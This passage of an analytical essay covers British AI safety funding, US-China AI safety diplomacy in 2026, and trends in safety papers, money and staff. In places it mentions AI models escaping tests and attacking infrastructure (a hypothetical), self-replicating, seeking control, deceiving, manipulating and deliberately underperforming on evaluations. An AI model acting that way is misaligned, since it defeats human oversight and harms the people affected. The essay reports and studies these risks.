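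By then the main argument was independence. Members of Parliament had warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for essential technology, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said similarly in October that "we cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." Most of the technology he meant is American. Britain's industrial policy is therefore partly a response to dependence on its closest ally, whereas Alvey responded to a competitor that Britain feared would overtake it.

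In September technology executives asked the government to invest £20 billion in sovereign AI, about 300 times AISI's regular annual budget. They warned that Britain could otherwise lose resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*).

### Safety's share of the money

The October 2026 announcement gave less to AI safety research than its total for security suggests. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) shows that £415 million of the £621 million listed went to four security programmes. Most of that was for using AI to defend against other dangers, with £165 million for biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence. AISI's £120 million, 19 per cent of the £621 million, was the only part mainly for finding out whether AI itself is safe. It was still twice the £60 million that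 the Sovereign AI Fund received in the same package.

Public spending on computing power and AI firms is much larger than AISI's funding over a longer period. AISI will receive £384 million over four years if it keeps its £66 million a year and gets the extra £120 million in that time. The table compares this with public commitments to computing, chips and British AI firms. The totals for these commitments depend on which announcements overlap.

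| Assumption | Computing, chips and firms (£ million) | AISI (£ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The £1.1 billion plan already includes the original £500 million fund | 1,160 | 384 | 3.0 to 1 |
| The plan and the fund are separate | 1,660 | 384 | 4.3 to 1 |
| They are separate, and £1.5 billion of existing public computing programmes also counts | 3,160 | 384 | 8.2 to 1 |

The middle row is the most reasonable guess. The last row probably counts some computing twice. All three rows leave out the £250 million and £100 million that Kendall listed, because the larger sums may already include them.

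Other uncertainties could move the ratio in either direction. Counting ARIA's programme would raise the safety total. AISI also has priority access to the £1.5 billion of computing, so some of that spending helps safety researchers. But the table counts all of AISI's work, including its work on fraud, as safety research. The four-year period is also an assumption. Over two years AISI would have only £252 million, and the middle ratio would be 6.6 to 1.

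Safety research fares worse when only new money is counted than it does in the totals. If the £1.1 billion was all new in 2026, ministers added £1,160 million for computing, chips and firms that year and £120 million for AISI, a ratio of nearly ten to one. Funding for safety research would then have grown, but its share of AI spending would have fallen. It is harder to say how far rivalry caused this. Kendall wanted Britain to lead, but ministers also wanted jobs, and a government with no interest in competing with other countries might still have wanted a supercomputer.

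There is little sign that the money for computing and firms came out of AISI's budget. The chancellor increased both in the same week, and Burnham's later figures, which combine safety with other spending, could hide a cut only if the £120 million never arrived. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget allocated £500 million to testing advanced AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That sum covers far too much to use as a figure for safety research.

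### Foreign partners

Britain now works with other countries on safety while trying to compete with some of them in industry. The Alignment Project pays for research in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The Canadian research organisation CIFAR (2026) is funding four of the projects at $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year.

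So far the partners are allies and mostly American companies. No Chinese institution is among the project's named funders, and Kyle said in 2025 that AISI would share its research with "our allies". Burnham has gone further. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that he was opening AISI's expertise to other countries, and that he wanted the G20, which includes China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs it in 2027. He proposed four principles:

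- People can control AI and can tell when it is going wrong.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These are aims, with no figure for how much risk is too much, but AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham presented this work as part of Britain's role in bringing countries together and did not claim that Britain was ahead of other countries. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of part of the hearing, Burnham credits Sunak with founding AISI and calls it "a global asset".

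AISI also depends on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests. Developers let it test models before release, but no British law compels them to. Its grant programme takes money from OpenAI and computing power from Anthropic, and AISI is supposed to examine both companies' models. Capacity asked whether such funding was compatible with digital sovereignty. The companies' money has paid for research that might not otherwise exist, but a government that depends on them for access will find it harder to publish results they dislike.

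Liam Byrne, a Labour member of the committee, pressed Burnham on whether the companies would really accept the four principles, reminding him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on its use of AI. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the companies directly, and that some people in the industry had told him governments needed to intervene.

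## China, and the safety talks between Beijing and Washington

Andy Burnham hopes China will sign his compact on AI, while Trump and Amodei both cite China as a reason for America not to slow down much. Who is right depends partly on what the Chinese government wants from AI and whether it will work with a rival on safety.

### What China's plans say

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. In the English translation by DigiChina, an American project on Chinese technology policy, the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and notes that other leading countries are using it to strengthen their economies and security. The State Council cited this rivalry, but it had domestic reasons too. It expected AI to drive economic growth and to help with an ageing population and scarce resources,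 much as Japan's planners had in 1981.

The plan set targets for three dates:

| Year | China's standing in AI | Core AI industry (billion yuan) | Rules and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the leading countries | 150 | First ethical norms and rules, in some areas |
| 2025 | Ahead in some technologies | 400 | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control safety risks |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | 1,000 | Fuller laws and ethical norms |

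Safety therefore had deadlines of its own from the start, and the State Council wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". But Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so an English translation can make a passage about censorship or hackers look like one about alignment. A Chinese ministry can also move from safety to security without changing its wording, whereas the British government had to rename an institute to do so. A 2024 technical standard uses the word broadly enough to cover political content. It lists 31 risks that companies must check for before they offer a chatbot to the public, and the first group is content that violates "core socialist values".

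However, some Chinese documents are plainly about losing control of AI. In 2021 a government expert committee issued ethical norms requiring that people be able to suspend an AI system at any time. In 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that future systems might copy themselves, acquire outside resources and try to seize control from humans. This is a more detailed version of the "runaway computer" on the Japanese list of 1981. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as unprecedented opportunities, and in the same speech called for self-reliance in the technology.

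### Whether China is in the same race

American officials usually describe a race to build the most powerful AI first. Recent Chinese plans focus more on putting AI to use. In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, the State Council aimed for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but set no date for AGI. Two months later, in its proposals for the next five-year plan, the Communist Party did use the language of a contest, but the "commanding heights" it called on the country to seize were in AI's industrial applications.

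Some Chinese companies are openly pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that it was his company's goal, and the head of Alibaba told investors much the same in 2025. The government could also be pursuing AGI without publishing a plan for it. The public documents therefore support only the conclusion that Chinese leaders want to compete with America in AI but have not told their officials that everything depends on getting to AGI first.

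If Beijing thought it was months from losing a decisive race, one would expect Chinese companies to buy every advanced chip they could get. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that they had ordered few of Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own. He thought its chip makers were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This looks more like a policy of independence than a sprint, but the evidence is rough. Bessent was defending his government's controls at the time, and a country preparing for a long contest might also put its own chips first.

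The difference would matter in RAND's model of a race. In the example where coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 40, a country does better to accelerate if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to do so. If China cares mostly about using AI, it might value second place at 70. Accelerating would then lower China's payoff from 85 to 76 if the United States held back, and raise it from 64 to 70 if the United States accelerated. China would therefore do better to accelerate only if it thought the United States was more than 60% likely to do so. That would make China easier to reassure, but it would still have to believe the reassurance, which is harder when American leaders keep promising to win.

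### Who does safety research in China

China has no single equivalent of AISI. Its counterpart to other countries' institutes is a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of Chinese institutions launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The state backs many of the members, but the network seems to have published no budget to compare with AISI's £66 million a year.

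In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai laboratory tested leading models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception and self-replication. It set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and some of the reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. For biological and chemical weapons, the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. Those models are long out of date, but the laboratory and Britain's AISI were clearly asking many of the same questions, so a lack of common interests can't explain a lack of joint research.

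The longest-running contact between Chinese and American specialists is unofficial. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has worked with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019, according to the introduction to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). More than thirty people, including Colin Kahl, a former American defence official, attended the thirteenth round of their talks, held in Dubai in November 2025. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that they discussed a system for sorting AI risks into tiers and used specific scenarios to work out what each side means by "loss of control".

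These meetings continued while the governments were not talking about AI safety. But they are discussions among policy experts, and none has involved running experiments on a model.

### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) blames the poor result on a mismatch between the delegations, since the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that November that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but official contact on AI safety then stopped for about two years.

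Rivalry is partly to blame for that gap, since one side had come to Geneva to talk about chips, but the change of president probably mattered too. Carnegie argues that Washington should keep refusing to trade chips for promises about safety. That is sensible because if China expects concessions in return for safety measures, it has a motive to hold back even those it would want for its own protection.

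Trump restarted the talks when he visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that Washington had made no similar announcement, and that Trump's remarks suggested the two leaders had said little about AI beyond shared safety standards. His trade representative said they had not discussed chip controls. Chinese specialists were cautiously optimistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue* in the newsletter aisafetychina.

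In May, Bessent wanted something narrower, a "protocol" of best practices to keep AI models away from nonstate actors, such as terrorists, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports. This suits two rivals well, because neither gains if a terrorist group gets hold of a dangerous model. It would be awkward for China, though, because Chinese companies give away many of their best models, which a terrorist group could download without having to steal them.

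### What the September summit promised

Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, US and Chinese officials used the eighth round of their trade talks to hold what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

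The two governments described their AI dialogue in nearly identical sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. Both mentioned discussing "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council said "in November 2026". The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the State Council's English statement called it AI.

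Neither side promised joint research, shared safety standards or any limit on the speed of development, and neither defined what counted as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

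Analysts mostly judged the summit a small step worth taking. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make relations "more durable and institutionalized" and less dependent on how well the two presidents got on. He was speaking of the whole summit, which also produced a plan for better crisis communications between the two militaries. Sarah Kreps was more doubtful, saying in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also praised AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

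Trump's explanation supports her. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said at the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Rivalry did not stop the two leaders from agreeing on a warning system, but by Trump's account it was a reason not to go further. His doubts about the danger may have mattered as much.

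### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into the computers of a Chinese port. The port's engineers see an attack from American servers. Without a warning, Chinese officials may reasonably conclude that the American government ordered it, and may retaliate. A channel between the two governments would let Washington tell them within hours that the agents are out of control, which machines they are using and how to shut them out.

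For this to happen, the company has to notice the escape and tell its government, though the White House accord does not legally oblige it to. Officials then have to decide that the escape is serious enough to pass on. Chinese officials also have to believe the message, and they may doubt it because a government that had attacked the port deliberately would also call it an accident. American officials could offer the agents' logs as proof, but a rival could learn from them what the company's best model can do. Such a channel works best if the two sides have agreed beforehand what evidence to send.

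A Chinese commentary published a week after the summit raised many of the same problems. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, on what the November talks would cover, comes from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster and draws on conversations with people close to the negotiations. One of them explained that time had been very short in September, so the two sides had left the specifics for November. The commentary proposed three subjects:

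- how to classify AI risks by type and severity
- which incidents each side must report, how fast, in what detail, and what follows if it doesn't
- how to bring AI into wider exchanges and give more countries a voice

The first subject is close to what the unofficial group had discussed in Dubai a year earlier. This is some evidence that such meetings can help prepare official talks, although officials could easily have thought of risk tiers on their own. Joint research was not on the list. According to the commentary, cases can't be collected without reports, and nobody can learn how the risks develop without cases. If both sides opened such a collection to researchers, it would make incident reporting useful for safety research.

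### What happened in November

On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry told him to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said that Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". His remarks went further than September's statements and were the closest either government had come to proposing cooperation on safety research.

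Competition continued before the meeting. On 16 November, three days beforehand, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The same day, when asked about an AI supply chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of all humanity and objected to "closed and exclusive" circles (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Neither side cancelled the meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip curbs would test the improvement in relations afterwards.

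In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The official account, republished in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention a session of the dialogue. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on the same trip Trump told other Pacific leaders he opposed global rules that could stifle AI.

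The one new result came from Bessent, who told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. If so, they had extended the 2024 agreement from nuclear weapons to war in general. But Bessent first said the new agreement covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered major operations. A drone that picks its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention the agreement.

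There is no public sign that the dialogue met in November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a 24 November article on what the talks should cover next, still described the session as planned for that month. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the session had taken place or that they had exchanged testing methods. Officials may have met privately, or they may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the session. Trump and Xi meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

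The Caixin article is by Gilad Abiri, who had earlier attacked the idea that a country must give up regulation to stay ahead. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before releasing a system. This is a harder subject than incidents, because such requirements would take up companies' time whether or not anything went wrong.

### Talking about safety and working on it

The table separates the kinds of cooperation that the two governments discussed in 2026 from joint research, which they did not.

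| Form of cooperation | What the two sides share | Promise | Public result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warnings about a particular failure | Agreed in September | No known rules, staff or alerts |
| Government dialogue | Views on risks and benefits | Agreed in May and September | One session, during trade talks |
| Testing practices | Ways to check a model before release | Bessent expected an exchange | None announced |
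| Military decisions | A commitment to involve humans | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | No agreed text |
| Joint research | Experiments, staff and findings | None | None |

An alert about escaped agents would help people stop them, but it would not show anyone how to train agents that don't escape, as an exchange of testing practices could. If Chinese researchers found a good way to detect models that deliberately do badly in tests to hide what they can do, American researchers could use the method on their own models without either side revealing a model. Tests for biological weapons are harder to share, because a detailed set of questions and answers about making a pathogen is itself dangerous. Research on loss of control is therefore the most promising subject for two rivals, and it is the one that experts from both sides have already discussed.

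Putting the talks under the trade negotiators makes a three-year laboratory project less likely. The negotiators have the attention of both presidents, which the Geneva experts lacked, but they also deal with tariffs and chips and have little reason to set up such a project. The 1988 memorandum between Britain and ICOT was far less prominent than the September summit, but its purpose was to send researchers to Tokyo.

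It is harder to show that rivalry has displaced joint research between China and America. Nobody has pointed to a project that one government proposed and the other refused. The countries might have done little official joint research on AI safety even if they were friends, since both governments took up the subject recently.

### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026, between the two summits, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, according to AsiaOne's October story *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Preventing misuse is a plausible reason to restrict a model that is good at cyberattacks, but a weaker reason to restrict computing clusters, where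 the motive seems more likely to be keeping an industrial advantage.

The draft's effect on safety work depends on how a foreign researcher gets access to a Chinese model. It does not cover access through a website, an app or a programming interface, so a tester in London could keep sending questions to a model in Hangzhou. It also exempts technology already public, including published papers and the open models that AISI compared with closed ones in 2026.

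Unpublished work is more likely to need a licence. A Chinese company would probably need one to let a foreign institute examine a restricted model on the institute's own computers before release. A Chinese scientist might also need one to share an unpublished training method with a partner abroad, if the method were on the list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that until the final list takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology has to register in advance. These requirements would mainly burden the closest kind of cooperation, in which each side lets the other look inside a system before its public release.

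The draft could also affect new open models. It offers a simplified licence for open-source exports, but a company that has to apply may release later or keep its strongest model closed. That would make misuse harder, but it would also take away the models that outside safety researchers can study most freely, without asking either government.

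## Whether safety research has lost ground: papers, money and people

Safety budgets are hard to compare between countries because each government decides what counts as safety. Papers are easier to compare, since researchers everywhere publish in mostly the same journals and conferences, and one team can classify all the papers by the same rule. But a rising number of safety papers can be misleading if the rest of AI research is growing faster.

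If a country's researchers publish 1,000 AI papers in one year, 30 of them about safety, and 3,000 five years later, 60 of them about safety, then safety's share falls from 3 per cent to 2. The new share is the old share multiplied by the growth factor for safety papers (here 2) and divided by the growth factor for all AI papers (here 3). If rivalry caused such a fall, the displacement would be relative rather than absolute, because the number of safety papers still rose.

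### Papers by country

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO trained a machine learning model to find AI safety articles in a huge collection of academic work. It counts only articles with an English title or abstract, and it credits each article to every country where one of its authors works. The table compares ETO's figures for safety research from 2019 to 2024 with its figures for all AI research. The last two columns are calculated from the others and the total number of AI papers.

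| Country | Safety papers | Growth in safety papers | Growth in all AI papers | Safety's share, whole period | Change in share, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 35% | 4.5% | +23% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 119% | 1.5% | +112% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 43% | 3.9% | +67% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 48% | 3.2% | +48% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 212% | 1.2% | +407% |
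| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 43% | 3.4% | +66% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 14% | 1.6% | +102% |

Safety papers grew faster than AI papers overall in all seven countries, the opposite of the imaginary case. China's share more than doubled but is still a third of America's. Among the most cited tenth of papers, Chinese researchers contributed to 33 per cent of those on AI in general and American researchers to 24 per cent, but on safety the figures were 16 per cent for Chinese researchers and 30 per cent for Americans.

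The result depends on what safety research is compared with. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that the number of papers on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, grew by 886 per cent over the same years. The number of safety papers grew more slowly than that in every country in the table except India. Someone who worries mainly about the most advanced models could fairly say that safety research has lost ground to research on those models. But there were few papers on language models in 2019, which makes the percentage growth look enormous, and some of the papers about them are also about safety.

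ETO defines safety very broadly, as it acknowledges in *Still a drop in the bucket*, and includes subjects such as gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting the examples from which a system learns). A narrower definition gives a much lower count. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the Chinese group Concordia AI, found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models over the previous half-year, whereas ETO's total for China works out at 94 a month.

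Comparing one edition of ETO's figures with the next is also risky. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that 40 per cent of the safety papers from 2017 to 2022 had American authors. The share was 30 per cent in the following edition and 21 per cent in the latest, but this may not reflect a real American decline. The number of American papers also fell, from about 13,500 to 11,829, even though the latest edition replaced 2018 with 2024, a much busier year. Only a change in the data could explain that fall, and ETO did improve its records of where authors work.

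The count also leaves out most publications in Chinese because, as ETO's *Documentation* explains, Chinese policies have made data on them difficult to obtain. If Chinese researchers write up safety work in English more or less often than other AI work, the table misstates China's share.

### Papers at the main conferences

A newer, narrower count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, runs into 2026 and covers the papers accepted by the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The analysts used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by title and abstract. They counted only work on misaligned or dangerous advanced systems as safety, and put fairness, explanation and factual accuracy in separate categories.

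| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the total number of accepted papers grew by 38 per cent, so safety's share of the total rose by nearly half.

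Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that "responsible AI" had stayed at about 8 per cent of papers at the same three conferences since 2019. Both results can be right, because Stanford HAI used a keyword search that included privacy, fairness and transparency. Many people were already studying those subjects in 2019, when research on dangerous advanced models barely existed. Safety research in the narrow sense may have grown partly at their expense. Britain's AI Security Institute made a similar shift when it gave up work on bias, but researchers could have produced the conference trend by choosing their own topics, without government influence.

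Stanford HAI's figures by country show the most dramatic change in any of these series. American researchers had 788 responsible AI papers accepted at six conferences in 2024 and 394 in 2025, while China's total rose from 322 to 812. The American total halved in the year Trump returned to office, but this is weak evidence of displacement because researchers did much of the work for 2025's papers before he took office. The change is also suspiciously large. The proportion of papers with American authors fell from 62 per cent to 26 per cent in twelve months, which would have required a great many research groups to stop at once. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's general lead in AI publishing. That lead is years old, so it doesn't explain a sudden change. A difference in how the two years' papers were matched to countries seems at least as likely an explanation.

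The conference totals also don't show which kinds of safety research are growing. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 were on interpretability and 457 were on training models to behave as intended, which also makes the models better products. Only nine were on controlling untrustworthy models. That count is too low because much of the work on control comes out as reports and blog posts. Even so, a company or a government could publish more safety papers every year while neglecting the problems that matter most.

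### Money

Charitable funding has grown even faster than research output. The largest private funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to AI safety, security and training new people for the field. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

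Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 private funders, with combined giving of about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Some of these figures are partly guesswork, and some grants are counted twice because funders give through one another. The 2026 total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and by November had not published a list of its grants in this area. Excluding that sum and two funders for which Manifund has no 2025 figure, the expected 2026 total is still 2.6 times the 2025 total. Private safety funding would have lost ground to AI spending only if AI spending had grown even faster.

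Government money is harder to add up. The £27 million in the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project includes contributions from charities and companies, so adding government and charity totals would count some of it twice. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation run a programme called AI Forge with help from CAISI. It pays university researchers to study interpretability, control and robustness, with awards of about $1.5 million for a year, according to Manifund. Trump's AI Action Plan had recommended almost exactly this kind of programme but provided no money for it. A plan for winning a race therefore seems to have led to some safety grants, though their total value is unclear.

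Growth on this scale can hide a government's cuts. If Britain had closed the AI Security Institute in 2026, saving its £66 million a year, the combined total would still have more than doubled. Charities can also fund cooperation when rivalry keeps governments from working together. The Astralis Foundation, which planned to raise and give about $100 million in 2026, supports safety research capacity and international cooperation in Asia, including China.

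### People

Funding buys less research when researchers are scarce. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the organisations it funds to budget for higher salaries. If funding triples while the cost of each researcher doubles, it pays for only 50% more researchers.

Some grants may mainly move people between organisations. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who has been chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. Resolution may do more with him than the institute could, but a total of grants would not show whether Britain had gained or lost safety researchers.

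Many of the best-paid specialists work for AI companies, which don't publish comparable staff figures. In March the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to estimate them in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson 2026). She describes spending on safety roles as something like a rounding error compared with what the companies spend on making their systems more powerful. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. Mentat points out that the count doesn't define "safety role" and combines very different companies. OpenAI had about 200 safety staff and xAI reportedly two or three.

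A share of all employees is also a poor guide to research priorities, because a company that hires 500 salespeople lowers the share of its staff who work on safety without taking anyone off safety research. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found that over a year sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's openings and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. It would be more useful to compare the number of safety researchers with the number of researchers who make models more capable, but Olson's total doesn't allow that comparison.

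In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke tried to infer companies' priorities from what they publish. Finke had a language model classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety. Readers soon found problems with this method. Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate website that Finke hadn't searched. More seriously, leading companies publish very little of what they learn about making their best models more capable.

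Secrecy can even raise safety's share of published research. Suppose a company produces 20 safety papers and 80 on capability, and publishes them all, so that safety makes up 20 per cent of its published work. If it then hides 50 of the capability papers from competitors, safety's share doubles to 40 per cent, although nobody in the company has changed what they work on. Fiercer competition could therefore make safety research look healthier. The conference figures may have the same problem, though to a lesser degree, because most of their recent growth came from outside the specialist safety organisations. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text the analysts could obtain, only 150 had a link to an organisation or funder on their list.

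### Whether rivalry explains the trends

Safety's share of conference papers rose from 6.1 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, and researchers finished most of that year's papers after January 2025, when Trump returned to office and talk of a race grew louder. If that talk had seriously displaced published safety research, the share would probably have stalled or fallen. The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, when it almost tripled, most likely because ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, gave researchers a powerful system to worry about and study. The slower growth since then could reflect a little displacement, but most new subjects slow down after their first boom.

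The United States looks slightly worse than other countries, because its politicians talk more than most about winning and its safety share rose least in ETO's table. But its share was the highest over the period, so it had less catching up to do. China's share more than doubled, although its government had been describing AI as a field of international competition since 2017. ETO's figures end in 2024, before the Action Plan.

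Rapid progress in AI makes the timing harder to interpret, because it encourages both rivalry and safety funding. Coefficient Giving attributes its expansion to the speed of that progress and to a wave of new donors it expects, and does not mention competition with China. The same progress makes politicians worry about falling behind. Safety funding and talk of a race can therefore rise together, even if the talk keeps funding somewhat lower than it would otherwise have been.

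Nobody can observe how much safety research there would have been without the rivalry. If safety would otherwise have reached 10 per cent of the 2026 conference papers, rivalry has reduced the number of safety papers by about 200, but if it would have reached only 6 per cent, rivalry has added about 280. The published figures would be the same in either case. Country counts for 2025 and 2026, using one definition and one set of author records, would narrow the range by showing whether safety research slowed more in the United States than in countries whose leaders seldom speak of a race.
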